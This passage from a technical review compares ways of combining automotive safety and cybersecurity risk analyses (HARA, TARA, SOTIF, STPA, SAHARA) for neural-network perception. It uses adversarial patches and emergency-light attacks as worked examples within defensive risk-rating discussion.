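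Because the same principles apply to safety and security, each team can build an assurance case with a similar structure, in which evidence supports the claims. The teams write their cases in a common modelling format and link related records. For example, the security team might record that a printed patch hides stop signs from the detector, and link this to the safety team's record of the hazard "car fails to stop at a junction". If the security team later finds that the patch also works at night, that finding prompts an update to the hazard record. Johnson and Kelly expect that software could partly automate this.

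They do not specify when the exchanges should happen or what the teams must hand over at each. For a detector, it would be sensible to hold them when the driving function is defined, when each team completes its first list of hazards or threats, and when the release decision is made. The teams would also need to meet whenever someone retrains the network or reports a new attack.

The framework has no rule for settling conflicts. If the security team wants a change that makes the detector worse in fog, the linked records would show the disagreement and the claims it affects, but not which team should prevail. Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist from one field would have the oversight or authority to judge effects in the other. A manager responsible for both fields would have to decide, and would need a criterion for doing so.

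Johnson and Kelly's paper is a proposal and includes no trial on a real system. Its diagnosis fits what participants told Troubitsyna and colleagues at a seminar five years later, that companies often keep safety and security in silos. The participants agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 provide no clear method for integrating security risks into safety assessments, and that companies had developed their own protocols as a result. They wanted a more unified approach, so the seminar report supports Johnson and Kelly's diagnosis more than their remedy. Separate teams are already common, but agreed exchanges between them seem to be much rarer.

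### The link that TARA already contains

The standards already provide for one exchange between the two analyses. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate the safety impact of an attack in a TARA on the severity scale from ISO 26262. An outcome rated S3 counts as severe, S2 as major, S1 as moderate and S0 as negligible. If an attack could make a car miss a pedestrian, the security team can therefore take the S3 rating from the HARA instead of inventing its own measure of injury.

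The link carries severity but not exposure, which is reasonable because an attacker can choose the street and the time of day. More importantly, it carries no information about the detector, because it leads to the HARA and not to ISO 21448, under which engineers record insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A security analyst can follow the standard and learn how severe the harm from missing a pedestrian could be without learning that the detector already misses pedestrians in low sun. The link also runs in only one direction, since no HARA rating would change if the security team found an easy attack.

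Even two safety analyses of the same function can disagree, so a rating can mislead without its reasons. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, studied a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard was that the perception software might wrongly judge a road suitable. Their HARA rated the function QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. Their SOTIF assessment of the same function found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, which required further assessment of the remaining risk.

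The ASIL table gives QM for S2 and C2 only if the exposure is E2 or lower, meaning the situation is rare. A security team that received only "QM" would not know this and might dismiss the function as harmless, although an attacker could deliberately create the rare situation. The safety team should therefore pass on the scenario and its separate severity, exposure and controllability ratings.

### Who owns an adversarial input

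Separate safety and security analyses work only if each problem is assigned to one of them, and adversarial inputs could go to either. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch treat their stop-sign patch as a SOTIF problem. They argue that engineers have to find the source of an output error, such as brittleness, because different triggering conditions can produce the same error and need different remedies. Yan and Yin observe that research on adversarial examples is usually classed as cybersecurity. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026) likewise lists adversarial manipulation as a security threat, along with data poisoning and model theft.

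The wording of ISO 21448 partly supports both sides. Its definition of a triggering condition does not mention intent, so a patch on a sign fits it. The standard also covers effects from the vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure. However, its definition of misuse excludes use of the system intended to cause harm, and it leaves attacks that exploit "vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434. Which side the wording favors then depends on whether a brittle detector counts as a security vulnerability.

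ISO/SAE 21434 appears to treat an exploitable weakness in a perception network as a cybersecurity vulnerability. The standard defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, and a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit as part of an attack path. An attacker who sticks a patch on a sign never touches the car's electronics, but the standard's definition of cybersecurity also covers threats to a vehicle's functions, such as stopping at a stop sign.

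ISO/PAS 8800 does not settle whether safety and security analyses should be separate. ISO says it covers undesired safety-related behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. A missed sign is an output insufficiency whether a patch or mud causes it. However, the scope statement does not mention attacks, and the table relating the document to other publications omits ISO/SAE 21434. The trade publication Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* nevertheless lists cybersecurity among the areas the document addresses. ISO/TS 5083, a specification for the safety of automated driving systems, is more likely to bring safety and security together. Simkin (2021), describing it while it was still a draft, wrote that it would outline cybersecurity considerations at every step of development.

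Together, the standards suggest dividing the problem between the safety and security teams. ISO 21448 excludes threats, but it does not exclude a weakness merely because a threat could exploit it. The safety team can therefore handle the detector's brittleness and its consequences for the car, while the security team handles the attacker, the attack paths and the feasibility rating. Neither team should close its record before the other has responded.

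Without such a rule, each team has a reason to decline the problem. The safety team can cite the exclusion of cybersecurity threats, and the security team can reply that the remedy is better training data, which it does not control. Tesla, for example, told the PaniCar researchers that its bug bounty programme, one channel for security reports, does not cover changes to the environment. ISO could clarify the boundary soon, since its catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) marks the standard, ISO 21448, as "to be revised".

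### How the law divides the matter

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicles in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity and has to assess the risks for each vehicle type. According to Stroud (2025), the regulation became mandatory in the EU for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. An annex lists threats that manufacturers have to consider, mostly to servers, communications, software updates and stored data. The closest match to an adversarial patch is an entry on false sensor information, which gives the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. However, the magnet makes the sensor measure wrongly, whereas a camera that films a patch works correctly.

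UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, treats safety and security separately. It sets its own requirements for detecting other road users and driving safely, but refers to Regulation 155 for proof that cyberattacks do not impair the system. The UN forum responsible for both regulations set a mid-2026 target for a wider regulation on automated driving systems, but it is unconfirmed whether the forum met it. If the wider regulation also leaves security to Regulation 155, manufacturers will continue to prepare separate evidence for safety and security.

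The EU AI Act brings safety and security closer together but still treats them separately. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and makes the same provider responsible for all three. One paragraph of the article covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Another, on cybersecurity, covers attacks by unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, including data poisoning and adversarial examples.

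Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules for AI safety components under those laws. Carmakers may eventually face a version of Article 15, but Regulation 155 is the more immediate obligation.

### A comparison with medical imaging

Medical device regulation in the United States follows much the same model as Johnson and Kelly's. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical device cybersecurity recommends a security risk assessment alongside a separate safety risk assessment. The FDA separates them because historical data cannot provide the probability of an attack, so the security assessment should focus on how exploitable a vulnerability is. Findings about security risks that could harm patients then have to be included in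 the safety assessment. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the cybersecurity threats.

This division is easier to apply to a hospital scan than to a road sign. Someone who wants software to overlook a tumour will usually have to alter the image file, the scanner or the network between them. Security engineers can prevent or detect this with access controls and digital signatures, while the safety team handles scans blurred by a patient's movement. On the road, an attacker can alter a stop sign without access to any computer, and no digital signature can prove that the sign looks as it should. The medical example supports separate analyses, but it does not show that security specialists alone could handle adversarial inputs to cars.

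### The emergency-light case in two separate teams

In the PaniCar study, emergency lights made detectors stop detecting a parked car. This case shows what each team would contribute. If the teams followed their own procedures without sharing results, their records might look like this.

| | Safety team | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A police car stands on a dark road with its lights on | Someone operates emergency lights to disturb passing cars |
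| Consequence | Collision with the parked car, rated up to S3 | The same collision, rated severe |
| Further rating | Exposure to such scenes, and whether the driver can still brake | Time, knowledge and equipment the attacker needs |
| Evidence | Recordings of real emergency vehicles and long test drives | A search for the light patterns that harm detection most |
| What the record lacks | Patterns and places that an attacker would choose | How often ordinary police stops cause the same error |

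The gap in the safety record could matter even if nobody ever attacks a car. In the PaniCar tests, one detector coped well with a set of blue lights but much worse with a red-and-blue set, which is the combination police cars in some countries use every night. A safety team that recorded only blue lights would have found little wrong, while a security team looking for the worst pattern would be more likely to find the problem. The security team could also learn from the safety team's recordings which harmful patterns are already common on the road and would therefore attract little attention if an attacker used them.

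Neither team could repair the weakness with its usual tools alone. The security team cannot require police cars to authenticate their lights to every passing camera, so it depends on the developers to improve the detector. The safety team might retrain the network, see better average results on police vehicles and close its record. An unusual flash pattern could still make the new network fail, and the security team might not even know that the network had changed. Linking the two teams' records would prevent this oversight if any change to the network reopened both.

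Crash reports are harder to divide. A company that sends accidents to its safety team and attacks to its security team has to know which one occurred, and it cannot tell from the detector's log. A crash beside a real police car would normally go to the safety team. A crash caused by someone who set up similar lights and left before the investigators arrived would probably go there too. Both teams would need to see every crash in which the detector lost an object, before anyone had decided whether it was an accident.

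## The case for one risk assessment that starts from the network's weaknesses

Safety and security teams that exchange records still keep separate lists, and the weakness that connects a hazard to an attack may appear on neither. Pavlitska and colleagues propose a single assessment. For each of the five insufficiencies, analysts work out how it could cause an accident and how an attacker could exploit it, then rate both. HARA and TARA keep their usual steps, but both start from the same property of the network.

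Pavlitska and colleagues kept HARA and TARA because the main automotive standards already mandate them, so manufacturers have people who know how to carry them out. They want to change the focus, because a typical HARA or TARA covers every possible malfunction of a vehicle without picking out the ones that come from a neural network. They also compared nine standards and regulations and concluded that these do not fully cover the five insufficiencies.

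Safety engineers had already begun to work from lists of network weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues organise their analysis around "safety concerns", known problems of DNNs that can make a driving system unsafe. The joint workflow also considers how an attacker could exploit such weaknesses.

### The workflow step by step

The workflow begins with one item definition for both procedures. Pavlitska and colleagues choose a DNN-based perception module in a car at Level 3 or above, where the car drives itself at least some of the time. The module receives camera images and passes a list of objects or a segmentation map to the planner. Without a shared definition, the safety team could easily study only the braking function and the security team only the camera's data connection, and neither would examine the detector.

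The analysts then describe the item's function, which is to interpret the driving environment accurately in varied conditions, and consider how each insufficiency could degrade it. For the TARA, they also list assets. Pavlitska and colleagues list six and keep three: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the DNN, and the perception outputs. They exclude the runtime environment, the configuration and calibration data, and the model update and training pipeline because they judge that DNN insufficiencies do not directly affect them. They give each remaining pair of asset and insufficiency a security property and a goal. For example, when the asset is the DNN's behaviour and the insufficiency is lack of efficiency, the property is integrity and the goal is that the network delivers its results in time for planning.

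This choice of assets causes a small problem with data poisoning, one of the threat scenarios. Pavlitska and colleagues assign it to the behaviour of the DNN, where the damage appears, but the attacker gets in through the training pipeline, which they left out of their list of assets. An analyst who followed that list strictly might never ask who can upload images to the data set.

In the third step, the analysts write down hazards in the HARA, one for each insufficiency, and ten threat scenarios in the TARA. Each threat scenario should describe an attacker, a means of attack, the vulnerability and the expected outcome.

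The fourth and fifth steps are ratings that give each hazard an ASIL and each threat scenario a risk level. Pavlitska and colleagues rearrange the TARA to begin with the insufficiencies instead of the assets, so a reader can compare the two procedures row by row.

In the last step, mitigation, the analysts write a safety goal for each hazard and decide how to treat each threat. High-risk threats need strong measures such as adversarial training, sensor fusion or software that detects attacks while the car is driving. Medium-risk threats need further analysis or partial measures, and the manufacturer may accept or monitor low-risk ones.

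Joining the two procedures is most clearly useful for the weakness called lack of plausibility. The hazard is that a false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre, and the safety goal requires plausibility checks on the perception outputs. The threat is that an attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene. The treatment is also a plausibility check, so one piece of software could serve both purposes.

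The rows for lack of efficiency contain a conflict that separate teams might not have noticed. The safety goal requires perception to deliver its results within safety-critical deadlines, but in the TARA, Pavlitska and colleagues rate the delay of perception outputs as a low risk and decide to accept and monitor it. A manufacturer cannot accept a delay that its own safety goal forbids. Putting the two decisions side by side makes the conflict visible, but the workflow has no step for resolving it.

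### How the five insufficiencies compare

For each insufficiency, the table below lists the hazard and the threat scenarios that Pavlitska and colleagues rated, with each scenario's feasibility and risk level.

| Insufficiency | Hazard in the HARA | Threat scenarios in the TARA | Feasibility | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalization | The car fails to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions and collides | An unseen object makes the network fail; a shift in the data makes detection fail | Medium; medium | High; high |
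| Lack of efficiency | Perception responds late, so the car does not brake or steer in time | Fast-changing scenes slow perception; late output affects planning | Medium; low | Medium; low |
| Lack of explainability | Engineers cannot validate or debug the network, which hides its failures | An attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium | Medium |
| Lack of plausibility | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | An attacker inserts an inconsistent object | Low | Medium |
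| Lack of robustness | An adversarial input causes a misclassification and unsafe behaviour | A crafted object disturbs the sensor data; manipulated images poison the training data; a sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium; high; medium | High; high; high |

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that how critical an insufficiency is depends on whether the analyst asks about safety or security. They consider generalization and robustness important for both. They judge that lack of plausibility has a relatively low safety impact but presents a higher security risk, because an attacker could mislead the system without triggering the usual safety responses.

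That contrast may come partly from assuming different cars. They rate the plausibility hazard's controllability C2 because a driver can possibly regain control, but they rate the robustness hazard C3 because they assume a driverless car. In a driverless car, nobody could cancel the false braking either, so the plausibility hazard would also get C3, which would normally raise its ASIL by one step. The workflow does cover Level 3, where a driver is present, but then the robustness rating should assume a driver too.

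The security side of the contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because the plausibility threat is rated medium, the same as the explainability threat and the higher-rated of the two efficiency threats. Its rating is higher only when compared with the insufficiency's safety rating, and that comparison assumes that an ASIL and a risk level measure the same thing.

### Threats without an attacker

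Four of the nine rated threat scenarios do not involve an attacker, so they do not meet the workflow's own description of a threat scenario. "Unseen object causes model failure" could describe a sofa that fell off a lorry. The shift in the data, the fast-changing scenes and the late output could also happen without an attacker.

Pavlitska and colleagues could reply that these are abbreviations, since their earlier list of threat scenarios includes an attacker in each case, such as one who deliberately places an unfamiliar object in front of a vehicle. This explains the wording, but the feasibility ratings have the same problem. They rate both generalization threats as medium because the input is rare. Rarity matters for accidents, since a car may seldom meet a sofa on the road, but it hardly matters when an attacker can put one there. They rate the late output as low because it is an "internal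 issue", which does not measure how hard it would be to cause the delay on purpose.

The plausibility rating is based on the fact that a monitor could detect the inconsistent object. But a plausibility check is the recommended treatment for this threat, so the rating relies on a protection the car may not have yet. Without the check, feasibility should be higher, and the case for installing it would be stronger.

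An analyst can easily correct these errors by writing the attacker back into each scenario and rating the effort the attack would take. But the errors are also easy to make in a joint assessment, because the same people describe the same weakness twice within a short time and can carry their reasoning about the accident over to the attack. Separate security analysts would be less likely to make them, since they start with attackers.

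### A hazard that assumes an attack

The HARA contains the opposite mixture. Its hazard for lack of robustness is misclassification caused by crafted adversarial inputs, although HARA is meant for unintentional malfunctions. Including this hazard makes sense because if a sticker makes the detector miss a car, the vehicle behaves exactly as it would after an accidental miss, and the people in it need the same protection.

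The more serious problem is that the row leaves out rain, dirt and low sun, which can also cause failures in a network that lacks robustness. These disturbances have no row of their own. The generalization hazard covers some of them, because it concerns unfamiliar conditions, but a network trained on thousands of images with raindrops on the lens may still fail when a drop covers a cyclist. An analyst could fix this by writing two hazardous events for robustness, one for natural disturbances and one for any attack found feasible in the TARA.

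The row for lack of explainability does not describe a hazard in the sense of ISO 26262. According to *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), the standard requires engineers to define hazards at the level of the vehicle so that they can estimate the consequences. Being unable to debug the network is not a vehicle-level hazard like failing to stop for a pedestrian, because a car with an inexplicable network may drive perfectly well. Pavlitska and colleagues derive a sensible safety goal from this row, that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures, but it would fit better as a requirement on all the other rows than as a goal for a separate hazard with its own ASIL.

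### How much the ratings depend on who assigns them

Pavlitska and colleagues say the key limitation of their analysis is that they assigned risk levels subjectively. They relied on their own judgement, without incident data or ratings from other experts.

Their best defence is that HARA normally works this way. The 2020 paper on hazard identification cites Van Eikema Hommes, who found that ISO 26262 lacks specific guidance on identifying hazards in a structured way. The standard suggests two established techniques. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a group applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to each function. Both help engineers find hazards, but neither gives them a way to choose between C2 and C3 for a hazard.

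Three sources rate controllability differently even though they all assume that nobody is watching the road. Under the rules of the SAFARI benchmark, a driverless car is rated C2, while Pavlitska and colleagues rate it C3. *SaSeVAL* (2021), a method for planning safety and security tests, gives an example in which a car in automated mode receives no warning of roadworks ahead and does not hand control back to the driver. It also rates controllability C3, because the driver is not supposed to monitor the road.

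A fixed rule like SAFARI's makes ratings repeatable, since any two people or language models who apply it will get the same answer, but that answer can still be wrong. A benchmark that scores a model against such a rule measures how well the model follows the rule. A model that rated a missed pedestrian C3 would lose marks, even though many safety engineers would defend that rating.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the ASIL table amounts to adding the numbers in the severity, exposure and controllability ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any rating, gives no ASIL. A disagreement of one class in one rating therefore moves the result by one letter, and two such disagreements in the same direction move it by two, provided that both sums give an ASIL.

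This may be tolerable for Pavlitska and colleagues' purpose, which was to find the areas that deserve closer investigation. The order of the five insufficiencies matters more for that than the exact letters, but the order is uncertain too, as the plausibility example showed. If several teams rated the same five hazards independently, the spread between their results would show which differences are larger than the disagreement among raters. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest validation by several experts as future work.

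Warg, Johansson, Sanfridson and others raised a deeper objection in 2020, arguing that the HARA of ISO 26262 is not directly suitable for automated driving. The number of relevant driving situations may be vast, and the car's own decisions affect how often it gets into them. For example, a car that slows down whenever its camera is dazzled will seldom approach a hidden obstacle at full speed. Its exposure therefore depends partly on its design, so an engineer cannot look it up in traffic statistics. The group proposes replacing ASILs with limits on how often each class of consequence may occur.

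### Why an ASIL and a risk level are hard to compare

The two results in the workflow measure different things, even if every rater agrees. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 26262 merges risk reduction and integrity when engineers determine an ASIL. Integrity is the probability that a safety-related system performs its functions satisfactorily under the stated conditions and for the stated time. An ASIL therefore measures how dependable the protection has to be, while a TARA risk level measures how serious a threat currently is. Analysts can lower the TARA risk level by adding a countermeasure that makes the attack harder, but a better detector doesn't change the ASIL.

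It is also doubtful whether an insufficiency should have an ASIL, since ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. According to *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023), engineers doing SOTIF work take the hazards from the HARA but do not use the ASIL. The hands-off driving function that Abbaspour and colleagues studied shows that a QM rating does not rule out a SOTIF hazard. A reader who saw a low ASIL beside lack of plausibility in the joint table might wrongly conclude that the network's plausibility needs little attention.

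Pavlitska and colleagues have a reasonable answer, because *Risk Management Core* notes that ISO 21448 mostly refers to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Severity and controllability describe the crash, so they apply no matter what made the detector fail. The workflow could keep these two ratings and drop the ASIL letter.

Starting from the network's weaknesses creates another difficulty for the ASIL, because in an ordinary HARA the cause of a malfunction does not affect its rating. A missed pedestrian on a city street gets the same ASIL whether the network lacked training images or a sticker caused the error. If two insufficiencies get different ASILs, it is because the analysts chose a different hazard for each. Pavlitska and colleagues pair robustness with misclassification and plausibility with false obstacles, but a network that lacks robustness can also report false obstacles. A larger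 table, with the insufficiencies as rows and the malfunctions (missed object, false object, late result) as columns, would avoid the problem. It would also show which malfunctions have several causes, and therefore which safety goals a developer cannot meet by repairing one insufficiency.

### Linking the two results

The workflow places the two results next to each other without a rule for combining them. An analyst can see that lack of robustness rates high on the security side but cannot tell whether this should change the safety goal, the ASIL or the order of the engineering work.

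*SaSeVAL* shows one way to make the connection. Its method uses safety goals from the HARA as objectives for both safety and security tests, and a higher ASIL can justify more testing. In the roadworks example, the ratings are S3 because workers could die, E3 from statistics on roadworks, and C3, which add up to 9 and give ASIL C. The safety goal is to avoid an ineffective warning without returning control to the human. A tester would then look for attacks that violate this goal, with as much effort as ASIL C justifies.

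The same rule could work for a camera. If the safety goal is to detect pedestrians reliably, testers would try patches, lights and projections as well as fog, and use the ASIL to guide how much testing they do. The rule is weakest on exposure, because an attacker can choose or stage the situation. If exposure in the roadworks example were E4 instead of E3, the sum would be 10 and the hazard would rise to ASIL D. A team that used the ordinary ASIL to plan security tests would therefore test too little in situations that rarely occur naturally but are easy to stage.

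When engineers identify the hazards of one item in a HARA, ISO 26262 also lets them assume that every other sufficiently independent system works correctly. In an analysis of a camera detector, they might assume that a lidar still works. This is usually reasonable for a random camera fault, but heavy rain or an object chosen by an attacker may defeat both sensors. The joint workflow has no step for questioning this assumption, though it would be a good place to do so because it already considers each triggering condition.

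This limits what Pavlitska and colleagues can claim about the path from an error to a crash. Their hazards go directly from a network error to a collision, and the ratings don't account for a tracker, planner or second sensor that might prevent it. They state that they did not aim to quantify threats or failure propagation exhaustively. Yet their conclusion calls for integrated assessments that capture how failures propagate between the two domains, which the workflow does not do. Engineers can use the workflow to decide which insufficiencies to trace through the vehicle first, but methods that analyse the control loop are better suited to tracing them.

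### Two older merged methods

Researchers combined safety and security analysis before neural networks became common in cars. Macher and colleagues introduced SAHARA (security-aware hazard analysis and risk assessment) in 2015. In SAHARA, analysts carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and also search for threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They rate each threat on three scales.

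- Resources run from 0, where everyday objects are enough, to 3, where the attacker needs advanced tools.
- Know-how runs from 0, no prior knowledge, to 2, detailed knowledge of the system.
- Threat criticality runs from 0, no security impact, to 3, where the attack could endanger lives.

A table converts the ratings into a security level from 0 to 4. A threat that could endanger lives also goes to the safety analysis. The newer workflow lacks this link, but in SAHARA it runs only from security to safety.

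The know-how scale doesn't suit attacks on a neural network well, because designing an adversarial patch may take an expert, but once the design exists, anyone can print and attach it. The same attack could rate a 2 when it is invented and a 0 a month later. An attack using emergency lights is easier to rate because it takes hardly any knowledge or equipment. With resources 0 or 1, know-how 0 and criticality 3, its security level is 4, the highest.

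Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which Schmittner and colleagues published in 2014, extends FMEA. Engineers go through the system part by part and list threats as well as failures for each part, with their causes and effects. They estimate how probable an attack is by scoring the attacker's motivation and capabilities and the system's reachability and unusualness, each from 1 to 3, and adding the scores. They then combine the sum with a severity rating.

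FMVEA's reachability score depends on network access. A camera with no internet connection scores low, although anyone at the roadside can put an object in front of it. The method also needs a list of the ways each part can fail. From experience, engineers know the few ways a pump can fail, but a detector's single entry "misses an object" covers countless combinations of light, weather, angle and object that they cannot derive from the design.

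SAHARA has no column for the insufficiency or the triggering condition either. With either of these older methods, an analyst could list a missed car once as a failure and once as the result of an attack without noticing that the network's sensitivity to flare explains both. This is the best argument for the approach of Pavlitska and colleagues, whose rows begin with the insufficiency and the triggering condition.

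*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck company Torc, adapts FMEA to neural networks in another way. It applies the version of FMEA that manufacturers use for production processes to the development of a machine-learning model. It divides development into eleven steps, starting with data requests and data collection, and examines what could go wrong in each. Engineers could use it to find the origin of an insufficiency, though it does not rate what happens on the road. If a data request omits emergency vehicles at night, they can correct it before anyone trains the network. The method could also cover the training pipeline, which the joint workflow sets aside, provided the engineers ask who could tamper with each step.

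### The emergency-light case in one table

Emergency lights are a useful test of the merged approach because they involve two insufficiencies at once. The detectors in the PaniCar study had been trained on too few lit vehicles at night, and flare disturbed their input. The illustrative ratings below assume a car with Level 2 driver assistance on a dark motorway and a stationary vehicle partly in its lane. For the attack, they use the verbal levels of Pavlitska and colleagues.

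| | Police stop | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiencies | Lack of generalization, lack of robustness | The same |
| Triggering condition | A police car's own flashing lights | Lights that someone operates beside a stationary vehicle |
| Output error | The detector loses the vehicle | The same |
| Harm | S3, fatal collision | High impact |
| Opportunity | E2, a few times a year for most drivers | Medium feasibility: lamps and a suitable place |
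| Driver's chance to react | C3, a distracted driver notices too late | No rating in the TARA |
| Result | ASIL B | High risk |
| Response | Detect stationary vehicles with flashing lights early enough to brake | Retrain, filter out flare, test the most harmful light patterns |

The accident rating changes easily with the engineer's assumptions. An engineer who expects drivers to meet such a scene every month would choose E3 and get ASIL C. Another might reason that the driver of a Level 2 car must watch the road, choose C2, and get ASIL A. NHTSA's findings on the Tesla crashes do not settle how controllable the situation is, because Autopilot gave up control just before impact but an attentive driver could have avoided some of the crashes. The attack rating is steadier because the scale is coarse. Pavlitska and colleagues give serious attacks a high risk level whether their feasibility is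 medium or high. Their scale would also rate this attack the same as a poisoned data set, though the two need quite different defences.

The empty cell also matters because the TARA by Pavlitska and colleagues doesn't rate whether a driver could still prevent the crash, so the same attack can get the same risk rating on a supervised car as on a driverless one. Analysts could copy the C rating from the accident column, as long as they remember that an attacker may choose a bend or a moment when the driver has no time to react.

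The merged table improves the response because it lists both insufficiencies and both triggering conditions together, which makes retraining, flare filtering and a search for the worst light patterns parts of the same task. The YOLO detector needed both retraining and flare filtering before its confidence rose substantially.

The measurements from the PaniCar study don't change any cell in the rating rows. Engineers have to test the detector to find out how often it loses a police car. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* describes how to build such tests from the same hazards. Engineers start with the conditions they designed the function for, such as motorways at night, and add one triggering condition, such as flashing lights, so that they can identify the cause of any failure. Later rounds can combine conditions, which for these detectors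 would mean adding rain or a second set of lights.

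## The case for tracing errors through the control loop

The joint workflow of Pavlitska and colleagues starts from the network and skips the steps between the network's errors and a collision, so it cannot show where else engineers could intervene. Supporters of systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start instead with something the car must not do, such as failing to brake, and trace it back to every condition that could cause it, whether accidental or deliberate.

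### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed STPA, which rests on an accident model in which losses result from interactions that violate a system's safety constraints, even if no component has failed. A car whose detector meets its specification and whose planner follows its rules may still hit a parked lorry because nobody specified what the planner should assume when a detection flickers.

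*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes four steps. Analysts first name the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned cannot accept, such as injury. They then identify hazards, which in STPA are system states or sets of conditions that lead to a loss when combined with worst-case surroundings, such as "the car is too close to an obstacle to stop". Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the car must keep a safe distance.

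Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of the system as a set of feedback loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a process through actuators and receives feedback through sensors. The controller has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. For automatic emergency braking, the driving software is the controller, the brakes are the actuators, the moving car is the process, and the camera and detector supply feedback. The driver is a second controller who watches the road and the dashboard.

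In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, answer this for a car's brake command:

- The car does not brake although an obstacle is closer than the safe distance.
- It brakes although the obstacle is farther away than that.
- It brakes too early or too late.
- It brakes for too long or stops braking too soon.

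Each entry includes the context, because whether a brake command is safe depends on what is in front of the car.

The last step is to find the loss scenarios, also called causal scenarios, that explain each unsafe action. The controller may have a flawed algorithm, or its process model may be wrong because feedback is missing or false. Or the controller may issue the correct command and the brakes may fail to carry it out. A missed pedestrian is a case of false feedback. The planner's process model shows a clear road, and the planner responds correctly to that model.

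Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, compare STPA with older methods from the viewpoint of the carmaker BYD. They consider FMEA weak on common-cause failures and conflicts between components, and fault trees weak on unknown failures and environmental factors. They also cite a comparison by Schmidt and others in which STPA identified many types of failure in autonomous vehicles and, unlike FMEA and fault trees, could include human error. However, a count of failure types does not show how many would lead to a crash.

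### What STPA-Sec and STPA-SafeSec add

Young and Leveson adapted the method to security in 2013 as STPA-Sec. The steps stay the same, but analysts identify vulnerabilities instead of hazards. Yu and colleagues explain that supporters prefer this to listing threats because controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats and can also protect against threats nobody has thought of yet.

The comparison only partly fits camera perception. A detector cannot be walled off from its surroundings, because the camera has to admit everything in view, and developers do not know how to remove all of a network's insufficiencies. With STPA, however, they can put the protection elsewhere in the control loop. A car that always drives slowly enough to stop within its reliable detection range is protected against glare, stickers and future attacks.

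The analysis starts from the unsafe action, whatever its cause, mainly because a constraint on an action such as braking applies to accidents and attacks alike. Analysts therefore do not have to decide at the outset whether an event belongs to the safety team or the security team.

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that STPA-Sec gives no guidance on deliberate scenarios, leaves out data exchanges that play no direct part in control, and cannot cover properties such as confidentiality. For example, an analyst who works back from braking errors would not find the risk of someone stealing a car's stored video. Yu and colleagues propose a variant that follows data flows instead of control actions. Applied to a Bluetooth car key, it identified more information-related problems than the original.

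Friedberg and others combined STPA and STPA-Sec in STPA-SafeSec, which adds security constraints and links the abstract control structure to the physical components. For example, the abstract diagram shows perception sending the object list to the planner. The component diagram shows which computer produces the list and which network carries it, and analysts need that information to trace an attack path.

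### Fault paths and attack paths in one tree

In a *Sensors* paper, Li and colleagues built on STPA-SafeSec to join HARA and TARA for connected vehicles. Their component diagram includes the car's interfaces to the outside world. They also added a four-layer loss-scenario tree. The top layer is one unsafe control action, and the second contains the components that could cause it. The third lists the six STRIDE attack types and accidental failure under each component. The bottom layer contains the paths by which a fault spreads or an attacker proceeds. AND gates join events that must occur together, and OR gates join alternatives.

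The researchers tried the method on the automatic emergency braking of their own experimental vehicle. Their tree shows why the car might brake while an obstacle is still a safe distance away. An attacker could make the lidar report an obstacle that does not exist, overwhelm it with light, or send forged commands to the brake controller through the car's communications unit. The same components could also fail by accident.

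Li and colleagues then rate each attack path with a single matrix. Its cells follow a simple rule:

risk level = severity + controllability + attack feasibility − 2

Feasibility runs from 1 to 5. The resulting level cannot fall below 0, and levels above 7 are not normally acceptable. Needless braking at motorway speed has severity 2 and controllability 3, and the attacks have feasibility 3, so the level is 6. A second table converts that level into ASIL C and a security risk level of 4 out of 5.

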